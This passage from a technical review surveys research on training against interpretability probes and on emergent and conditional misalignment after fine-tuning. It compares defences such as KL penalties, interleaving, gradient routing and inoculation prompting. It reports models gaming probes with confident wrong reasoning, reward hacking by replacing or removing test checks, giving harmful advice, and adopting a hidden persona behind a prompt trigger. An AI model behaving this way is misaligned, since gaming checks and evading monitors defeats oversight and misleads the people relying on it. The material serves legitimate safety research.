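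The probe had learned to detect a style that usually accompanied correct answers. In normal training, solutions with phrases such as "step by step" and verification words were more often right, with a correlation of 0.32. In the run without earlier reinforcement learning, the model wrote tidy, confident reasoning with wrong arithmetic. Every answer contained at least three of seven such stylistic features, compared with 15% of a normally trained model's answers, and the correlation fell to 0.03.

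Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this to the policy having gradient access to the probe. In the terms used here, it was a score-only reward, because no gradient passed through the probe. The scores came from a copy of the model that the software reloaded from the latest checkpoint every round. A permanently frozen copy would have stopped changes in the policy's activations from affecting the score, but it probably would not have prevented this failure, since the misleading style was in the text itself. The frozen copy alone is therefore unlikely to explain why RLFR held up. RLFR also multiplied the score by quality ratings and trained a much larger model on a different task.

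Combining the probe with a reliable check prevented the collapse that occurred when the probe was the only reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the output of a program that checks the equation. The program gives wrong answers at most 0.1, so they couldn't earn more than that however high the probe scored them. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the program's output alone, but the difference wasn't significant when they counted one answer per problem.

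In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tests an internal reward without any training. The robot's control model, Octo-Base, proposed several short sequences of actions in a simulator, and the software carried out the one that scored highest on selected sparse autoencoder features. These features tracked the task and its phases and were associated with success in a small pilot. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in one of four episodes, the same as when the software chose at random or by random features. Octo-Base succeeded in all four on its own. Four episodes are too few to measure a success rate, but they show that a large rise in the internal score can bring no visible benefit.

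A probe can also be accurate but unnecessary. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on addition and subtraction with a checker that also accepted the result of ignoring every minus sign. The model didn't exploit this loophole until its prompt included the wrong number as a hint and an example of copying it. It then switched entirely to copying within about five training steps. A probe on the copied answers reached an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every case. Before the model began its answer, when a warning would have been useful, the probe's AUC was 0.565, barely better than chance.

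When the checker also required written working, the model did the arithmetic rather than learning to fake it, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was one very small model on an artificial task, so larger models may well learn subtler ways to fake it. But for behaviour that a simple program can detect, a probe has to offer some other advantage, such as lower cost.

### The dispute over training on interpretability

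Some AI safety researchers think that developers shouldn't train on readings of a model's internals. Wehner and Fritz cite Zvi Mowshowitz's name for the practice, "The Most Forbidden Technique". The critics want to use interpretability only for testing, never for training. If a model's outputs are bad, developers can look for the cause in its written reasoning, and if they can't trust the reasoning, they can look at its activations. Once the activations have been trained against a probe too, a clean reading might mean that the model has improved or that the probe no longer works, and developers have no further source of evidence to check.

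Defenders of the research reply that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures fail sooner than others. They also argue that internals can provide information that outputs can't. A model might give a good answer because it classifies the prompt as a likely test, and a reading of its internals could in principle distinguish that from a good answer given for the right reason. They add that interpretability includes many tools, so if training makes a linear probe for one concept unreliable, a different kind of probe or a probe for another concept may still work. Some also doubt that current tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test.

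Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by the company's chief scientist Tom McGrath, accepts that simply training through a probe teaches a model to fool it. McGrath argues that some methods avoid this by not opposing what the model learns from the data. If the model needs a concept to fit the training data, blocking one direction only leads it to express the concept in another way. But if the model can do well without the bad behaviour, giving it up may be easier than evading the probe. McGrath gives RLFR as an example of such a method, and proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another.

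The critics can answer that two tools may depend on the same internal features, so training on one could weaken both. The held-out and retrained probes in Wehner and Fritz's experiment are a small test of this, and they mostly kept working. But they were the same kind of probe, used to detect a behaviour that is visible in the text. Testing the critics' main worry would require a different kind of detector and a behaviour that isn't visible in the outputs.

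People also disagree about whether it is safer to keep the gradient out of the probe. One argument for doing so is that an accurate probe mostly rewards real differences in behaviour. Suppose 16 of 32 answers contain a hack, and the probe judges 95% of each kind correctly. About 15 honest answers and one hack then pass, so the update mainly favours honesty. A gradient through the probe can instead lower the score by shifting the activations slightly, even if the behaviour stays the same. On the other hand, reinforcement learning might teach the model a more general way of avoiding detection, whereas a gradient through one probe may make only that probe unreliable. The experiments above don't settle this, because none of them compares the two designs on the same task with the same training method.

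Retraining the probe during a run raises a similar problem. A new probe can detect a representation that has moved, but training then optimizes against the new probe too. Repeating this enough times might produce a model that no probe of that type can read. Some defenders of training on internals therefore prefer to keep the probe fixed during the run and train a new one only afterward. Others reply that a representation won't necessarily become unreadable later just because it has moved once.

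Whether a company should train on its probes or only test with them depends on how often training fixes a misaligned model and on whether the company would discard models that fail the test. Suppose that of every 100 models a company might train, 50 would be aligned, 40 would be misaligned in a way its probes can detect, and 10 would be misaligned undetectably. If the company uses the probes only for testing and discards every model that fails, 10 of the remaining 60 are misaligned, or 17%. If it trains on the probes instead, each of the 40 detectable models becomes either aligned or undetectable. When 30 become aligned and 10 become undetectable, 20 of the 100 models are misaligned, which is worse than testing alone. Training on the probes gives a better result only if it makes more than five sixths of the detectable models aligned. This assumes that the company would discard every failing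 model and start again. If it would release some of them anyway, a smaller fraction would be enough.

Critics also fear that commercial pressure will lead AI companies to adopt any internal reward that improves their models unless somebody first proves that it hides bad behaviour, and they object to a company selling such methods to leading developers. Some defenders reply that adding probes to a large developer's training system would be difficult enough to prevent hasty adoption. That is not very reassuring for score-only rewards, which only require running the model over its finished answers once more and recording a number. A standard reward model already works much like this, using a linear layer to read a score from a network's final activations. But the reward model is usually a separate network, so developers don't lose a way of inspecting the policy by training on its score.

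## Preserving alignment during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for a purpose other than alignment, such as answering legal questions. The loss then has no term for good conduct, and training can make the model's conduct worse. In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, in 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick cash.

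Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define emergent misalignment as a rise in misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning, on prompts and in content outside the training subject, that doesn't just reflect a loss of ability. Bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice therefore doesn't count. The effect can also arise from reinforcement learning, as Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

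Most studies ask a model a few open-ended questions, often the same eight, and have another model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so rates are safer to compare within a study than between studies. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways.

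### Why a narrow loss can cause a broad change

A token-level loss on bad medical advice constrains the model only on medical prompts, so training can lower the loss by making the model give bad advice either just about medicine or about everything.

A model with two trainable numbers shows why the second change may be easier. Suppose the tendency to give bad advice is $y = b + wm$, where $b$ affects every answer and $w$ acts through a signal $m$ that is 0.5 on medical prompts and 0 on all others. Both $b$ and $w$ start at zero, and the loss on medical prompts is $(y-2)^2$. Each training step changes $b$ twice as much as $w$, so training ends at $b$ = 1.6 and $w$ = 0.8. The tendency is then 2 on medical prompts and 1.6 on unrelated ones, so 80% of it has spread. A solution that affects only medical prompts, $b$ = 0 and $w$ = 4, fits the data equally well but is more than twice as far from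 the start.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that real models have a similar asymmetry. According to the description of that work in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment confined to one subject and requires a smaller change to the weights.

In the two-number model, a prompt that partly resembles a medical one activates $m$ a little, so it gets slightly worse advice than an unrelated prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models. The researchers measured how far 822 chatbot requests lay from the average fine-tuning prompt, using each model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how evil the model's answers to the same requests were. Requests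 closer to the fine-tuning prompts tended to get more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 requests, at the layer that gave the best result, so distance must predict single answers less well. Open-ended requests also lay closer to the three advice datasets, which may explain part of the correlation for those datasets. The insecure code dataset had no such overlap.

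Format also affected the spread. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as either code or advice, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. The test questions were ordinary chat, which resembles advice more than code.

### The same answer under two prompts

A model can learn different things from the same target tokens, depending on the prompt. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares two datasets that contain identical insecure code. In one, the user asks for ordinary programming help. In the other, the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. In earlier experiments, the first dataset caused broad misalignment and the second did not.

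The user's request changes the activations and errors that make up the gradient. Giordani computed gradients for one attention matrix in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The gradients were often similar for examples from the same dataset and often perpendicular or partly opposed for examples from different datasets.

However, Giordani subtracted the mean from the gradients before comparing them. If that mean covers both datasets, the subtraction exaggerates the contrast. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The result is good evidence that the user's stated purpose changes the gradient, but weaker evidence that the two datasets push the model in opposite directions.

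### Where the defences act

Eight kinds of defence try to keep fine-tuning from spreading bad behaviour. They act on different parts of training:

| Defence | What it changes | What it needs besides the task data |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The loss, through token probabilities | A reference model |
| Activation penalty | The loss, through the residual stream | A reference model |
| Preventive steering | Activations during training | A vector for the unwanted trait |
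| Safe LoRA | The finished weight update | Weights from before and after alignment training |
| Gradient projection | The gradient | Examples of good behaviour |
| Gradient routing | Which weights each example updates | Labels for some bad examples |
| Interleaving | The data | Examples of good behaviour |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt during training | A description of the unwanted trait |

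The two penalties are easy to write side by side. If $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the new task, Kaczér and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{KL}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{LDIFS}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \|h - h_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

LDIFS is an existing method for preventing a model from forgetting concepts. Here $h$ is the residual streams at every fifth layer and every token position, concatenated into one long vector, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding vector from the original model.

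The text on which a penalty is computed matters as much as its formula. Kaczér and colleagues apply both penalties to the fine-tuning data. In the two-number model, this adds a term such as $y^2$ on medical prompts. With equal weights, $y$ settles at 1 instead of 2, and 80% of that still spreads. A penalty on unrelated prompts adds $b^2$ instead, so training can reach zero loss only at the narrow solution, where the model has learned the task completely and nothing has spread.

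Gradient projection also relies on unrelated examples. If $g$ is the gradient on the task and $a$ the gradient on examples of good behaviour, it trains with

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{\|a\|^2}\, a.$$

In the two-number model, $g$ is parallel to (1, 0.5), and $a$ is parallel to (1, 0) because unrelated prompts depend only on $b$. The projection leaves (0, 0.5), so only $w$ changes.

### Seven methods with little alignment data

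*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Each method also had only about 300 helpful, harmless and honest answers to use as examples of good behaviour. A method succeeded if the model gave bad advice about medicine and good answers elsewhere, because the study tested whether training can confine a behaviour to one subject.

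Adding the 300 answers to the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight raised alignment, but the model learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty on the 300 answers and DPO with aligned and misaligned pairs gave the best trade-offs. Safe LoRA, which projects the weight update onto directions that separate the aligned model from its base version, did worse, though developers can apply it after training.

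Their second test used a small Gemma model and problems about greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model became better at mathematics but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including about capital cities and medicine. To prevent this, each method used examples of the assistant correcting users about capital cities. KL again looked promising, as did a penalty on the squared distance between activations at every layer. Gradient projection gave the best combination of ability and honesty. The error bars were wide even with six training runs, so the order of these three methods could easily change.

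Every method seemed limited by what its corrective examples covered. For example, only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. In a simpler experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model a colour rule for seven categories of trigger word, then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples for one word from another category usually restored the original rule for that word and little else, whereas adding examples for five words from a category also improved accuracy on some other categories.

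One reader asked why KL did so much better than adding the same examples to the data. If the original model had written those examples, the two methods would have nearly the same objective, because cross-entropy on a model's own samples estimates the KL divergence plus a constant. So KL's advantage might come partly from using the original model as its target.

### Kaczér and colleagues' comparison

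Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each dataset had 5,400 training examples. In the interleaving runs, they added about 270 harmless requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the original examples.

They either picked these examples at random or selected them by comparing models. For each example, let $\ell$ be the average loss per token under the aligned model, and $\ell_{\text{mis}}$ the average of that loss over several deliberately misaligned models. The selection score is

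$$s = \frac{\ell_{\text{mis}} - \ell}{\ell + \varepsilon},$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ stops examples with very low losses from dominating. A high score means that misalignment makes the good answer much less likely, so training on the answer should counteract it. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent. The best version of the method therefore leaves out answers that begin with words such as "sorry". None of the misaligned models had seen the dataset under test.

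The table shows results averaged over the four datasets. "Other subjects" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low. "Trained subject" is the same percentage on the fine-tuning task, where a high number means the model learned the behavior in the data.

| Defence | 7B: other subjects | 7B: trained subject | 7B: incoherent | 32B: other subjects | 32B: trained subject |
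|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | – | – |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Selected interleaving was the best method overall because it prevented most of the spread of misalignment to other subjects while still letting the model learn the task. Its advantage was less clear on the larger model, where KL and preventive steering left less misalignment on other subjects. With 50% extra data instead of 5%, selected interleaving reduced this misalignment to 0.3%. Each score comes from one training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

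LDIFS, which the paper's summary table leaves out, had almost no effect. Average misalignment on other subjects stayed between 18.6% and 19.9% as the penalty's weight rose from 0.01 to 1. The penalty may have been too weak, so this result may not count against activation penalties in general. At a weight of 1, KL cut misalignment on the trained subject to 2.3%, while LDIFS left it at 36.0%, so LDIFS was probably not constraining the model much. A fair test would raise the weight until the penalty began to interfere with learning the task.

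Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the defences hinder harmless learning. One task was to simplify arithmetic expressions after swapping the meanings of the operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38% on the three versions of this task, and most defences did about as well. The model trained with a KL penalty scored at most 1%. The correct answers are very unlikely under the original model, so a KL penalty on the task data discourages learning them. A KL penalty on separate alignment examples, like the one Azarbal and colleagues used, wouldn't directly discourage this learning, but neither group tested this.

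The problem didn't appear on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. KL regularization scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Preventive steering scored 48.9% over five runs, and Kaczér and colleagues suggest that it may prevent overfitting.

Preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning. Training with GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With an "evil" persona vector active during training, accuracy ended at 66% or 38%, depending on the vector's strength. The vector may make the model's answers worse because the model writes them itself while the vector is active, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the vector supplies a trait that the training text already shows. Inoculation prompting and interleaving left the gain from GRPO intact.

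### Location against data

KL and LDIFS used the same text in this comparison, so the difference in their results seems to favour constraining outputs rather than activations. But their penalty weights aren't on the same scale, and LDIFS was never strong enough to limit what the model learned. The activation penalty was among the more promising methods in Azarbal and colleagues' sycophancy test, which applied it to alignment examples.

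The effect of the data is clearer. Interleaving keeps the ordinary token-level loss and changes only the examples, yet it did better overall than either penalty. Adding about 300 examples failed to help in one study, while adding about 270 random examples, drawn from requests on many subjects, removed most of the spread in the other. Variety probably explains part of the difference, since Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they switched to a more varied safety dataset.

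Kaczér and colleagues also interleaved answers that the original model had written. Compared with random interleaving, this cut incoherent answers on the 32-billion-parameter model from 7.4% to 1.8%, but misalignment on other subjects barely changed, from 5.2% to 5.1%. The source of the answers therefore doesn't seem to explain all of KL's success in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment.

### A penalty on selected features

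An activation penalty can also target the features that carry the unwanted behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice made it misaligned. They looked for sparse autoencoder features whose average activity had changed, then tested each by steering. They kept 20 features for which steering in the direction of the change made the original model misaligned and steering against it repaired the misaligned model.

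During a new fine-tuning run, the loss penalises any rise in features that promote misalignment. If $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ and $z_k^{\text{ref}}$ its activity in the original model, the penalty for such a feature is

$$\lambda\, \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{ref}}\big)^2.$$

For features that suppress misalignment, the loss penalizes decreases in activity instead of increases. It ignores movement in the safe direction and changes in other features. Averaged over six subjects, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%, while performance on the trained task fell by 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features, identified using only financial advice, worked for all six subjects. Penalizing random features had no such effect.

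This result shows that an activation-level loss on the task data can work. It also supports the suspicion that LDIFS was too weak. Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed a weight of 1,000 to halve misalignment, but the two penalties are on different scales, so their weights aren't directly comparable. In their own tests, their method gave a better trade-off than KL, preventive steering or inoculation prompting.

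The features may not transfer to every kind of data. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between directions from medical advice and insecure code.

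### Gradient routing

Gradient routing leaves the loss unchanged and controls which weights each example can update. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradient along each path back through the network by a number, usually 0 or 1, that depends on the example. The forward pass is unchanged. Developers can direct the updates from unwanted examples into one part of the network and delete that part after training.

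The method is attractive mainly because it doesn't need complete labels. In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and routed corrections for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also came to represent related words they hadn't routed, such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon". If bad behaviour works the same way, labelling some examples may be enough to collect the rest in the same place.

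Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used this against reward hacking. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. They add two sets of new neurons, "retain" and "forget", to every feed-forward block and freeze the original weights.
2. The model writes answers with both sets switched on, and a monitor flags some of the hacks.
3. A flagged answer updates only the forget set, at double strength. Other answers update both sets.
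4. The model also practises separate tasks without loopholes, using only the retain set.
5. After training, they delete the forget set.

The GRAFT experiments used Qwen3-8B and arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both a solution and the function that checks it. The monitor detected only one kind of hack, replacing the check with one that always passes. Penalising flagged answers eliminated that hack, but the model learned to remove part of the check instead and did so in about 26% of answers. With GRAFT, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero after the forget set was deleted, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both sets learned from every answer, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the forget set was deleted, so the near-zero rate depended on the routing.

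Flagged answers keep their full reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding a hack from the monitor, whereas a probe penalty rewards any hack that the probe misses. GRAFT needs a suitable set of practice tasks without loopholes, and Ward and colleagues tested it against reward hacking, not emergent misalignment. In the same experiment, preventive steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, so it may still be useful in some reinforcement learning even though it failed on school mathematics.

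### Misalignment behind a trigger

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to every harmful training example and removes it after training. Harmful answers are more likely after such a prompt, so training needs to change the model less. The model can also learn to misbehave only when the prompt is present, which would reduce the training loss just as well.

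In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models often learn such a condition. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography without naming him. When asked its name in the format used in training, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation reduced this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine runs where inoculation had worked. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

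The problem also occurs with mixed training data. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%. Testing with the standard questions alone would have missed the misalignment in both models.

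Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem but did not solve it. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the exact prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training data, and 21.6% if another model had. Gautam and colleagues tried applying BCT after inoculation to close this gap.

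Inoculation can also begin in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, as in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model's misalignment rate on other subjects was 0.17, compared with 0.41 without inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well on other subjects and better on the trained subject.

### Further training

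A defence that works during one training run can fail in the next. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment spread again after a small amount of training without the KL penalty. One possible reason, based on the two-number model, is that without the penalty on $b$, any pressure towards small weights pulls the model from the narrow solution back towards $b$ = 1.6. Many training recipes include such pressure in the form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

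When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several passes through the data instead of one, misalignment gradually returned even though a strong feature penalty was still active. Freezing all the layers above the penalised layer didn't prevent this, but restoring that layer's original activations while the model wrote its answers did. The signal was therefore still passing through that layer, probably in features outside the 20 chosen for the penalty. Adding newly discovered features to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

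Later training on good data also has mixed effects. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared, but with the coding prompt they remained at 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. That is a large improvement, though a model with millions of users would still produce many such answers.

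Some apparent recoveries from misalignment come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length explained most of the almost immediate recovery seen after training on a few good examples. When response lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Kaczér and colleagues measured their defences after a single pass through the data, so their ranking doesn't show which ones would last through a second round of fine-tuning.
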